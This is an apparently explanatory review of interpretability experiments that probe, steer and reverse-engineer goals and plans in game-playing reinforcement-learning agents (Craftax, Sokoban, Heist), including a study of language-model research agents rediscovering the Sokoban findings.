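Bush picked Craftax because it seemed likely to encourage flexible, long-range planning. The game has no single final objective. Many tasks have prerequisites. For example, a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. Skills such as fighting and navigation are useful for many tasks, so an agent could benefit from a general planning ability that it can apply to one task after another. The agent trained for a billion steps.

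Bush trained linear probes to predict four things that might correspond to the agent's current goal:

- the next achievement it would complete
- the next type of item it would gather
- the next item it would craft
- the next visible square it would interact with

The probes did about as well on the raw observation as on the agent's activations. Bush also used the probes' weights as steering vectors, but this did not make the agent pursue other goals. Bush concluded that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals, at least not in a form this technique can detect.

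Comparing the probes with a baseline trained on the raw observation is a strict test that an agent with goals could fail. Activations can't contain more information than the observations from which the network computes them, so a probe that beats the baseline shows that the network has put some fact into a more readable form. Bush and colleagues could detect this in Sokoban because the future route of a box is hard to read off the board. In Craftax, a player who has no wood and is standing next to a tree will probably gather wood next. The baseline probe can predict this from the observation, so it would do well whether or not the network also stores "get wood" as a goal. Testing the probes only at moments when several tasks are equally sensible would be more informative.

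A linear probe also misses information that the network stores nonlinearly. Suppose two activations a and b can each be +1 or −1, and the agent goes for wood when they are equal and for stone when they differ. The product ab determines the goal, but a linear probe, which can only compare a weighted sum of a and b with a threshold, will get at least one of the four combinations wrong.

The labels may also be wrong, because the next item an agent gathers may be one it happens to pass on the way to its real objective. If an agent picked up coal while heading for a ladder, the probe would be trained to predict "coal" when the goal was the ladder.

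The failure of steering is better evidence because it tests what the agent does, not just what a probe can read, but it isn't conclusive. If the agent usually gathers wood when there is a tree nearby, the probe's direction for "wood" may mostly represent a nearby tree. Adding that direction to the activations then wouldn't necessarily give the agent the goal of getting wood.

### Transplanting a few thousand weights

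Bush then looked for goals in the network's weights. Earlier work on language models had shown that much of the effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, can come from a small fraction of the weights. Bush tried something similar with twelve new reward schemes. The agent could earn reward only for

- killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons
- making torches or arrows
- gathering coal, iron, stone or wood
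- placing stone on water or lava

with a separate training run for each of the twelve tasks. Each run lasted 50 million steps and penalised changes to the weights. Bush then took the original agent and replaced only the weights that had changed the most. If θ_i is an original weight and Δ_i is its change during fine-tuning, the new weight is

θ′_i = θ_i + Δ_i if |Δ_i| is among the k largest changes, and θ′_i = θ_i otherwise.

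Transplanting 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original agent to do as well at the new task as the fully fine-tuned agent. Bush measured this over 1,000 episodes per task.

The sets of weights were not arbitrary. When Bush repeated the fine-tuning for a task with five different random seeds for the environment, many of the same weights changed most each time. If the top 0.5% of weights were random in each run, the expected number common to all five runs would be

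5,000,000 × 0.005⁵ ≈ 0.00002

or practically none. Similar tasks also shared many weights. For instance, hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped considerably, probably because both need similar fighting and survival skills. Bush could also transplant the weights for two tasks together, averaging any that the two sets had in common. In most combinations, the agent then pursued both tasks.

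Bush's training method partly explains these results. The penalty on changes pushes fine-tuning to concentrate its effect in few weights, and all the runs for a task started from the same network, where the same weights were presumably the easiest to use. But since so few changes are enough, the original agent must already have had most of the skills it needed, and the transplant changed when it used them.

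### Reflexes that a researcher can strengthen

Bush considers two explanations. The transplanted weights might compute how attractive each action is for a particular goal, so that changing them makes the goal more or less important, or they might strengthen immediate associations between situations and actions. Bush thinks long-term planning is unlikely in either case and describes the agent as having "goal-conditioned reflexes" that are at least partly retargetable.

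For example, the original agent has reason to attack a cow occasionally because the player needs food. Fine-tuning could strengthen the link between seeing a cow and attacking it until the link overrides most other reflexes. The agent would then kill many more cows without representing dead cows as an outcome or working out how to bring it about.

Even tasks with prerequisites may not require more than this. The player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron, but the original agent already had a reason to make pickaxes because they count as achievements. A transplant that only made it mine more of the iron it came across would therefore increase its reward. A task whose preparatory steps the agent rarely takes in normal play would provide better evidence of planning. If the transplanted agent started taking those steps in the right order, its existing reflexes would be a less convincing explanation.

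The transplants also fall short of what Wentworth had in mind. Bush found no common set of weights that could direct the agent to any chosen goal. Each new task needed its own 50 million steps of training before anything could be transplanted, and the changes came from that training rather than from the researcher. Bush suggests that this limitation might matter less for agents built on language models, which may have learned about almost any goal a person would want to give them. The Craftax experiments don't test this.

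### Switching between coloured keys

In a smaller experiment, a researcher tried to make an agent's goal easier to find by training it to switch between two. The agent lived in a 4×4 grid with a moving obstacle and three keys, one blue, one purple and one of some other colour. Picking up any key ended the episode. Training alternated between phases in which the blue key earned a reward close to 1 and the others 0.1, and phases in which the purple key earned the high reward. The researcher hoped to find what differed between the two kinds of phase and edit it so that the agent would collect, for example, yellow keys without being trained to.

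The agent learned to switch quickly. By the end of most phases, its average reward for that phase's colour was between 0.9 and 0.95, and the result was similar with ten random seeds. At the start of training, it had needed longer than a whole phase to do that well on either colour, so something it learned in one phase must have been useful in the next. The researcher guessed that the network had a separate, modular representation of its goal.

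The observation gave the agent no sign of which colour was currently worth more, and the network had no memory. The difference between a blue-seeking and a purple-seeking agent must therefore have been in its weights, as with the Craftax transplants, and not in an activation that it could set for itself. "Quickly" is relative, since a phase contained 15 rounds of 32 parallel games with 512 steps each, or about 246,000 steps of practice. The agent could have kept its skills for moving and avoiding the obstacle and relearned which colour to approach, without having a general slot for a colour. The published results cover only this training stage. Finding and editing the goal were the planned next steps, so the experiment doesn't yet show that an edit could produce a yellow-seeking agent.

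### Why the results might differ

The Maze network has channels for the cheese, while the Heist network shares its channels between objects. The Heist study suggests that this may be partly because the Maze agent has a single goal and the Heist agent has several. But the two networks also differ in depth and training. The Maze agent's cheese was always in one corner region, while the Heist agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels. Any of these differences could have affected how the networks store their targets.

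The experiments also differed in what the researchers tried to change. The edits in Maze specified a location, which corresponds to a particular cell in a convolutional channel. Zeroing the arms in Heist relied on the same correspondence. A goal such as making a torch has no single location, and the Craftax network has no map-like channels in which Bush could have erased a region. Of the successful activation edits, only the Heist offset selected a kind of object and left the agent to locate it.

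The choice of technique may matter just as much. If the Heist study had tried only steering vectors for particular objects, the agent would have looked much harder to redirect than it was. Bush's attempts to change activations in Craftax used directions from probes, so they were more like the unsuccessful Heist edits than like the uniform offset. The offset would probably not work well on a transformer, because transformers usually include layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a set of activations and so would cancel most of a number added to all of them.

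In Heist, the order of targets never changes, so an agent can manage with a rough record of its progress and doesn't need to weigh one target against another. Craftax offers more choice, but the next step is often obvious from the surroundings, and an agent that reacts well to them can earn a lot of reward. Unlike Sokoban, neither game requires an agent to commit to a distant outcome and stick to it despite tempting alternatives.

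## Reading and changing the Sokoban agent's plans with probes

An agent could show every behavioural sign of planning in Sokoban without having any internal representation of its future moves. Bush and colleagues looked for such a representation in a DRC(3,3) agent that solves 97.3% of new levels from the easiest set. They then overwrote parts of it to see whether the agent would carry out a different plan.

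### Two facts about every square

What happens on a Sokoban square depends only on the squares next to it, so the researchers guessed that an agent would plan square by square. They defined two facts for a probe to read:

- the agent approach direction, which is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square
- the box push direction, which is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

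Each label has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. For example, four squares might lie in a row, with the agent on the first, a box on the second and a target on the fourth. If the agent moves right twice, it pushes the box off the second square and then off the third, so the box push direction is "right" for both and "never" for the fourth. The agent enters the second and third squares from the left. After the first move, both labels for the second square change to "never", unless the agent or another box will pass over it again later.

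The agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square, so the definitions cover how the agent arrives at a square and how a box leaves it. Probes for how the agent leaves and how a box arrives did somewhat worse.

The labels depend on what the agent does next, so the researchers let it play 3,000 episodes and labelled the squares afterwards from its recorded moves. They tested the probes on 1,000 more episodes. The 1×1 probes read a single cell of one layer, and the 3×3 probes also read the eight cells around it. Baseline probes read the same squares of the board itself. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the five answers.

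| Input to the probe | Box push, 1×1 | Box push, 3×3 | Agent approach, 1×1 | Agent approach, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board (baseline) | 25 | 52 | 23 | 46 |
| Layer 1 | 87 | 94 | 80 | 88 |
| Layer 2 | 93 | 95 | 86 | 89 |
| Layer 3 | 87 | 94 | 85 | 90 |

The 1×1 baseline is easy to beat because its only input is the content of a single square, such as a wall or a box. It failed to identify a single "up", "down" or "left". The 3×3 baseline is a fairer comparison, and probes on the agent's activations still beat it by more than 40 points. Adding the neighbouring cells also helped the baseline far more than it helped the probes on the agent, so the network seems to store most of what it computes about a square in that square's cell.

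### A map of arrows

Bush and colleagues applied the probes to every square and drew an arrow wherever the probes predicted a move. The arrows usually formed routes from particular boxes to particular targets, and often showed a complete solution early in the level. Most mistakes were in the agent's own path, especially where it walks without pushing anything. The researchers suspect the agent mainly plans where the boxes go and fits its own movements around that.

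The arrows show where things will move on the board, but not in what order. When two boxes are both ready to move, the arrows don't show which goes first. If the agent stored its plan as a list of moves, a probe should be able to read what it will do three or four moves from now. But larger probes, which had 10,240 weights and read a whole layer at once, predicted each of the next ten moves only slightly better than a baseline.

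The order of pushes often decides whether a level can be solved. The agent may work out the order as it goes, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan allows for either, because it only requires that a probe can predict what the agent will do once it reaches a given situation.

### How the plan takes shape

To watch a plan develop, Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, at the start of 1,000 episodes. After each tick, they decoded the arrows and compared them with what the agent later did. The predictions of the agent's path and the box routes improved over the 15 ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their agent, where the chains of arrows leading from the boxes also grew longer. They also found that plans improve faster than usual while the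 agent is pacing.

These scores measure how well the arrows match the agent's later behaviour, not how good the plan is. They could rise just because the agent had settled on a plan. But the agent also solves more levels after thinking steps, so at least some of the changes to its plans must be improvements.

In levels that Bush and colleagues designed to make the arrows easy to follow, some routes grew forward from a box and others grew backward from a target until the two parts met. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at once so that each half has less distance to cover. Several routes could grow during the same tick. Because convolutions cover the whole board at once, extending four routes takes the network no longer than extending one.

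The plans also responded to changes and conflicts. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the first step, the arrows shifted to a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows switched to the shortcut in some levels but kept to the old route in others. In several levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, and then one of the routes changed to a different target. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level in which their agent never makes this correction and keeps trying to put two boxes on one target.

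Even in levels with no player, the arrows linked boxes to targets, although in some cases the finished plan later disappeared. Training could not have rewarded this, so the network seems to have a general process for connecting boxes to targets that runs whether or not anyone can push the boxes. However, these are all selected examples, and simple local rules might be enough to make routes spread like this.

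A test with corridors gives firmer evidence about what the extra time is for. One box sits beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target seals the corridor and loses the level. The researchers made 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths and counted the thinking steps that the agent needed to solve at least half of them:

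| Corridor length (squares) | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking steps needed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

(The paper gives the second length as 4 in one place, but its description of the levels has 6.)

The agent therefore needed about one more thinking step for every four extra squares of corridor. An agent that simply recognised this kind of trap should not need more steps for a longer corridor. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew back from the far end, and the plan for the first box changed once the path reached the entrance. The probes show a route spreading along the corridor, though the delay alone could also come from a spreading danger signal.

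Bush and colleagues also checked whether plans and the benefit from thinking time appear together during training. They saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps than without them. Copies with more readable plans gained more from the extra time. This is weak evidence by itself, because most of an agent's abilities improve early in training. More specifically, copies whose plans improved more over the 15 ticks also tended to solve more extra levels, as expected if the agent uses the time to improve its plan.

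### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. If g is the list of 32 activations at a square and w_k is the probe's direction for answer k, they replaced g with

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers designed two kinds of level in which the agent normally takes a short route but could also take a longer one. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can take either of two paths to the area with the boxes. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either of two routes. Rotating and reflecting 25 designs of each kind produced 200 levels.

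In each edit, the researchers added the "never" direction to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had made the first move of that route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random directions of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent route, probe | Agent route, random | Box route, probe | Box route, random |
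|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits succeeded surprisingly often. There are only two routes, so disturbing the short one may be enough to send the agent along the other. Success rates also varied widely between random directions, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points. At layer 3, the probe directions outperformed random ones by more than 70 points for both kinds of route, but for box routes at layer 1 the difference was only about 25 points.

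The researchers marked only the first move of the long route, but in the examples they show, the agent filled in the remaining moves itself, and the decoded arrows followed the rest of the route. Blocking the short route also mattered. Without the "never" directions, the edits succeeded less often, and the drop was much larger for agent routes than for box routes. Edits that were too strong also failed, probably because they produced activations unlike those the network normally computes.

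In another experiment, edits improved the agent's play. The researchers built 200 more corridor traps, and the agent failed every one without thinking steps. Adding a single arrow marking the agent's entry into the corridor allowed it to solve levels it would otherwise have lost. The arrow did not specify pushing the first box aside, so the agent must have worked that out. The edits are unlikely to have merely disrupted the agent, since random damage rarely improves play.

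Which arrow worked better depended on the layer. At layer 2, an arrow for the agent's path worked well, while an arrow for the box did no better than a random edit. At layer 3, the box arrow worked better. Bush and colleagues suggest that, in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3, the network checks whether the agent's path conflicts with the box routes.

In all these successes, the agent still finished with every box on a target. The edits changed only how the agent reached its goal, so they don't show whether changing the goal alone redirects behaviour, which is the second of the four tests for retargetable search. A direct test would be to edit the activations so that the agent pushes boxes to squares that aren't targets and finds the routes itself.

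### A more exact edit for hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their own DRC(3,3) agent on ordinary levels from the hard Boxoban set, where greedy play doesn't work. Their probes used activations from all three layers, 192 per square. They excluded the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming. The box probe correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, which is longer than the 30 steps a typical solution takes on the training levels.

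Adding a fixed direction, as Bush and colleagues did, can push too hard in one situation and not hard enough in another. Taufeeque and colleagues instead made the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen value α. If h is the list of activations and p is the probe's direction, the edited activations are

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

where h·p is the current score and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in p.

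Suppose there are two activations and p = (3, 4), so ‖p‖² = 25. If h = (2, 1), the score is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10. If the target score α is 30, the score is 20 too low, so the edit adds 20/25 of p, or (2.4, 3.2). The new activations are (4.4, 4.2), and their score is exactly 30. Adding all of p would have given (5, 5) and a score of 35, which is not very different.

But suppose the network is very unlikely to make this move, with h = (−6, −3) and a score of −30. Adding p gives (−3, 1), which still scores −5. The minimal edit adds 2.4 times p and gives (1.2, 6.6), which again scores 30. If the score is already 30 or more, the edit does nothing. For probes with several directions to choose from, the researchers also set the scores of the other answers to zero.

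They then measured how often the agent's next action changed to match the edit.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave each square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave each square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

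Only the box probe has a strong effect on the agent's behavior. The probe for the next box predicts fairly well, but editing along its direction hardly changes what the agent does. Perhaps the agent doesn't store "the next box" as a separate fact, and the probe decodes it from the routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent tended not to follow an edit when the new push would leave a box stuck, for instance against a wall with no target along it. They therefore also calculated a best case by trying all three alternative directions for a box and counting a success if any worked without making the level obviously unsolvable.

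The average success rate of 49.3% is a better summary than the best case of 82.5%, because the higher figure could come from having three tries. Three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would produce at least one success 87% of the time, slightly more than the reported best case. For the agent's own direction, which averaged 7.1%, the same calculation gives 20%, almost exactly its best case. The best-case figures therefore don't show that bad pushes were the main reason for the failures.

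The researchers' second explanation for the failures is that they edited only the box's square, so the neighbouring squares still held arrows for the old plan. This fits a result from a nearly empty level, where they dictated a box's direction for four steps. The agent followed the edits, but when the edits stopped, it found a shorter route and took that instead. The network seems to keep revising its plan, while its tendency to move boxes to targets survives the edits.

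Editing could also make the agent more decisive. In a level with two equally good paths, the agent normally took three steps to the right, came back and went left. Editing its planned path on the first step made it go right and keep going.

Some other probes tested whether the agent represents facts about its own thinking. A probe for whether the agent is pacing reached an F1 score of only 31, compared with 13 for always answering yes. The critic's estimate of future reward was much easier to read, and a probe on a whole layer explained at least 97.7% of its variation. But the researchers found no pattern of different values for different routes. They think the probe was mostly counting the squares that the agent planned to step on, since each step reduces the reward. Whether this agent searches is disputed, partly because the researchers did not find separate values for competing plans.

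### Two sets of success rates

Bush and colleagues' 98.8% for agent routes and Taufeeque and colleagues' 7.1% for agent directions come from different tests, so the gap doesn't show that either result is wrong. Bush and colleagues built levels where the alternative route was always feasible, repeatedly edited several squares, and tested whether the agent eventually took that route. Taufeeque and colleagues took moments from difficult levels, edited one square, and tested whether the next action changed as intended. Many of the intended actions would have been bad moves, which an agent with a working plan would be expected to avoid.

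The two papers also used separately trained networks, different edits and different agent probes. One probe predicts how the agent enters a square, and the other predicts how it leaves. Taufeeque and colleagues may have the best way to reconcile the findings. They suggest that the agent follows its box plan when it has one to carry out and otherwise relies on its walking plan. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent has to walk to the boxes before it can push anything, so the walking plan determines the route.

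Taufeeque and colleagues call their tests more rigorous because they used 24,000 data points from hard levels, while Bush and colleagues used 200 "handcrafted toy levels". That is a fair description of the interventions, but Taufeeque and colleagues also say the earlier probes were evaluated on toy levels, when Bush and colleagues measured prediction on ordinary Boxoban levels. The toy levels also have an advantage over tests of single actions. Each has exactly two good routes, so they can show that an edit changed the agent's whole route.

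### Boards larger than any in training

The agent normally can't play on a bigger board, because its final dense layer accepts only a 10×10 grid (the 8×8 playing area plus a border of walls). The convolutional layers have no such limit. Taufeeque and colleagues removed the dense layer and put probes for the next action at every cell of layer 3. They combined the probes' outputs over the whole board, using weights fitted to copy the dense layer's choices on 3,000 levels. They didn't retrain the recurrent core.

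The replacement agreed with the dense layer on 77.9% of moves in medium levels, so it made a different choice more than once in every five moves. Even so, the modified agent solved many levels from a public collection designed mostly for human players:

| Size of level | Levels | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10×10 | 486 | 221 (45%) |
| Larger than 10 in one dimension | 203 | 38 (19%) |
| Larger than 10 in both dimensions | 484 | 64 (13%) |

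The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of the training levels, with a similar increase in boxes. It also failed more than half of the levels that fit within 10×10, so size isn't the only difficulty. Many of these puzzles are hard for people, and the crude output may make the agent fail some levels that the core had planned correctly. In most collections, two to four thinking steps helped a little and additional steps didn't help further, though one level needed 128.

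These results show that much of the agent's skill lies in the recurrent core and doesn't depend on the size of the training board. But the researchers found a limit when they built zig-zag levels, in which the agent has to push boxes from left to right through a series of vertical lanes. These puzzles are simple but have long routes. The agent solved every board up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 onwards, no matter how many thinking steps it had. When it failed, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but couldn't find the rest of the way.

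If the network could keep extending a route one square at a time, a longer route should only need more planning time. The sudden failure suggests that something else limits how far a plan can extend or how long the network can maintain it. On the third test, competence with distant targets, the agent generalises well beyond its training but not indefinitely.

### Other networks and another game

Bush and colleagues found the same two facts in a DRC with one layer and nine ticks and in another with nine layers and one tick, so the 3×3 arrangement of layers and ticks isn't essential. The nine-layer network solved 94.2% of new levels, and thinking steps let it solve 5.3% more of the medium levels. Its box plan was easiest to read in layer 8, but edits to the plan worked much better in layer 6. The later layers may hold copies of a plan that is already final.

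A residual network with no memory also seems to form plans. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks of layers. The box routes became easier to read up to about the tenth block and the agent's own path up to about the sixteenth, so the network may plan where the boxes should go first. In the four levels for which the researchers show the routes developing, the network completed a plan in only two. Edits to the first block redirected the agent, though they had to be four times as strong as in the main agent.

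Taufeeque and colleagues studied a different residual network with nine blocks. A probe on all its layers had an F1 score of 84.5, almost as high as for their DRC, although the best single layer reached only 63.9. They report no interventions on this network, so the only evidence that such plans affect behaviour comes from the 24-block one. Its plans don't improve from one move to the next, as expected for a network without memory. An agent can therefore represent a plan without memory, but memory allows it to keep improving the plan.

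The evidence from outside Sokoban is much more limited. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a 13×13 maze while avoiding ghosts, and probed the network but ran no interventions. Probes for the agent approach direction detected little. When the researchers limited the prediction to the next 16 steps, probes could predict which squares the agent would visit, but only a 3×3 probe could predict the direction well. The network may therefore spread the direction information over several cells, or may not store it at all.

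The decoded paths often led to a power pill or, when the ghosts were edible, to a ghost, and large parts of them could change at once. The researchers think their labels only approximate whatever the agent plans with. If the agent does plan a path to one object at a time, Mini PacMan would be a better game than Sokoban for finding a changeable goal, because the agent's target would vary while the game stayed the same.

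### AI research agents given the same problem

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) had six language-model agents investigate whether the Sokoban agent plans. Chung also co-wrote the original Sokoban paper. The six agents worked in Station, a simulated research community where they could run experiments, write papers and read one another's work. They received the game and a trained agent but not the original findings, and they had no internet access.

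Du and Chung divided the original findings into 11 points: four about probing, four about how plans develop and three about interventions. Over three runs, the research agents recovered an average of 8.33 points, or 75.8%. Two other automated research systems, Codex Multiagent-v2 and AI Scientist-v2, recovered only between 6.1% and 19.2%, mostly because they chose early on to probe for unsuitable things. When the researchers removed two features of Station that discouraged agents from changing topic too soon, recovery fell to 57.9%, with the largest drop in the points about interventions.

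This gives the original results some support, since several groups of agents arrived at similar representations and edits without being told to look for them. It isn't an independent replication, because the language models are newer than the Sokoban paper and may have learned about it in training. However, the other systems used the same or similar models and scored low, which suggests that memory alone was not enough. Some of the 11 points also concern methods rather than facts about the agent, such as testing the edits on levels with a short and a long route, so a research group could lose those points by testing the same idea in a different way.

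The scoring seems reliable. An author of the original paper judged six of the reports without knowing which system had produced them, and agreed with the automated scores on 64 of 66 points. The same author scored three quarters of the 24 other ideas that the research agents proposed themselves 1 or 2 out of 5, because they focused on minor details.

One of the findings the research agents failed to recover was that plans grow forward from boxes and backward from targets. The original paper supports this claim mainly with selected pictures of the decoded arrows, so an independent observation would have been most useful for this finding.

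## Reverse-engineering the Sokoban agent's planning from its weights

Pictures of decoded arrows suggest that the Sokoban agent's plans grow from both ends, but they cover only the levels that researchers chose to show. A mechanism found in the weights is more general evidence, because the network uses the same weights on every level. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plans of their DRC(3,3) agent to particular convolution kernels. They revised the paper for ICLR 2026 and renamed it *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Both versions describe the same mechanism, but the team has changed its mind more than once about whether to call it a search.

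### A channel for each direction

The network has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them and grouped them by what they seem to represent.

| Group | Channels | What an active square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
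| Combined paths | 29 | A mixture of two or more of the directions above |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's very next move |
| Objects | 8 | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown |

The 59 path channels are the channels for box movement, agent movement and combined paths. If a box stands on a square where a "box down" channel is active, the agent will push it down. The team's earlier probes added up information from these channels.

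Researchers can read the network's individual channels directly. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also trained sparse autoencoders on the network, but every feature they could interpret was already present in a single channel. The channels predicted moves better than the autoencoder features did, with F1 scores averaging 5.9 points higher.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover steps 10 to 50, so the network can store two different moves for the same square. If one box will cross a square to the right and another will later leave it downwards, a long-term "down" channel holds the later move while the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and the later move transfers to the short-term "down" channel. The network therefore records some of the order of its moves, which the decoded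 arrows didn't show. But this mechanism orders moves only where routes cross. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another.

To check their labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the later actions of the agent and boxes. The predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.66 for box channels and 0.51 for agent channels. With only the current board as input, the correlation was below 0.20. The unlabelled channels reached 0.40, not far below the agent channels, so some of them may also carry parts of the plan.

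The network must also turn a box route into a series of moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so the network copies the "box down" route into an "agent down" channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels also find a path from the agent to the box. Four of the next-action channels then extract the planned move at the agent's square, and the other four spread it over the whole board as input to the final dense layer.

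### Growing routes from both ends

In simplified form, each new activation h in a channel is

h = o × tanh(μ + i × j)

where μ is a constant, and i, j and o each depend on a weighted sum of nearby activations and the picture of the board. The value of o can be negative, which lets the network push an activation below zero. The formula ignores the cell state, a separate store that an LSTM carries from step to step. When the researchers replaced the cell state with its average at the start of each step, performance fell by about 21%. Doing the same to i, j, o or h left the agent unable to solve any level.

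The agent starts its routes from the input image. The kernels that feed this image into each layer have a combined span of 9×9 squares, so they can respond to a box or target several squares away. They activate a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading towards each target.

Plan extension kernels then lengthen these pieces. Linear kernels copy activation from a square to the next one in the same direction, with separate kernels for extending forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which adds a corner. The linear kernels have larger weights, so a route continues straight by default and turns mainly when it can't go further.

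For example, a row of six squares might have a box on the first and a target on the sixth. The finished plan should have "box right" active on squares 1 to 5, since the box needs five pushes. The picture might activate squares 1 and 2 from the box's side and squares 4 and 5 from the target's side. The next convolution fills in square 3 from both directions. It would also activate square 6, which would mean pushing the box past the target, but a negative signal from the picture and the target channels cancels this. Similar signals stop routes at walls and other obstacles.

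A 3×3 kernel can move information only one square at a time, but each of the three layers has its own path channels and extension kernels, so a route can grow by several squares per tick. On a 20×20 board, the routes extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target by the fourth tick.

Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a transition model, meaning a model of how actions change the situation, though the ICLR version says only that they represent part of one. That caution is justified, because the kernels encode how a box moves when the agent pushes it, which is only part of the game. To push a box around a corner, the agent must also walk to another side of the box, and the papers don't show how the network checks that the agent can get there.

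### Choosing between two equally good routes

In one of the researchers' levels, a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or by going right and then down. With three ticks per move, the choice develops as follows:

- **Tick 2:** Parts of both routes are visible. On the box's square, the "down" and "right" channels are about equally active.
- **Ticks 2 to 8:** The linear kernels extend the straight stretches and the turn kernels add the corners. Stopping signals keep both routes from running past the target or into obstacles.
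- **Tick 6:** "Down" has won on the box's square. The other route fades over the second and third moves.

The choice comes from a mechanism the researchers call winner-takes-all. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so a small lead tends to grow. A toy version with invented numbers shows how. Let d and r be the activations for "down" and "right", and update them with

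d′ = σ(6(d − r)) and r′ = σ(6(r − d))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

| Updates | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In the real network, "down" wins because its channel reinforces itself slightly more strongly than the "right" channel. This difference is a quirk of the weights and is harmless when the routes are equally good. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the two channels to zero, neither route could suppress the other and both stayed active.

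The long-term channels don't take part in this competition. If they did, a move planned for later could lose to a different move that the agent needs to make from the same square now.

### Backing out of a dead end

The extension kernels spread negative activations as well as positive ones, which lets the network abandon a route. Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate this with a 20×20 level in which a route growing backwards from the target reaches a junction where it can go straight on or turn. It goes straight on because the linear kernels are stronger, then meets a wall, turns, and runs into a second wall.

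At the second wall, the value of o becomes strongly negative and makes the channel's activation negative. The extension kernels carry the negative values back along the route, square by square, until they weaken the original choice at the junction. The network can then select the turn it rejected the first time, and the new route eventually joins the one extending from the box.

To test this, the researchers made the negative activations at the wall positive. The network then planned to push the box through the wall instead of abandoning the route.

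They then searched 512 levels for similar cases, in which a planned move lost more than half its activation in a single step just after a neighbouring square had gone negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They note that negative values in short-term channels have other uses, such as suppressing rival directions.

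The test probably somewhat overstates the mechanism's importance. A positive neighbour no longer weakens the planned move, but it also strengthens the move through the extension kernels. Setting the neighbour to zero would show more clearly whether the negative value had caused the loss.

### How much of the agent this explains

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should do more damage than erasing the memory of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by clearing the memory of one group of channels at a time, leaving in that group only what the network can compute from a single observation.

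| Channels without long-term memory | Fall in the share of medium levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The comparison between the two groups of 37 channels matters most because it rules out the number of channels as the explanation. Still, the 10.5% is not negligible. The unlabelled channels seem to matter more on difficult levels, and the researchers think they contain heuristics that influence which route the agent chooses.

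The researchers also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with their earlier probes.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier box probe | 82.5% |
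| Earlier agent probe | 20.7% |

The high scores for the next-action channels are unsurprising, because these channels feed directly into the agent's choice of move. The box channels score only slightly better than the probe, and the margins of error overlap. The agent channels improve on the probe by much more. All these figures are best cases, because an edit counted as successful if any of the alternative actions worked.

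Taufeeque and colleagues analysed only one trained network. They are fairly confident that any DRC(3,3) trained on Sokoban would work the same way, because separately trained copies perform similarly and also benefit from extra thinking time. But networks that behave similarly can still use different mechanisms, and the mechanism might also differ in other network designs or games.

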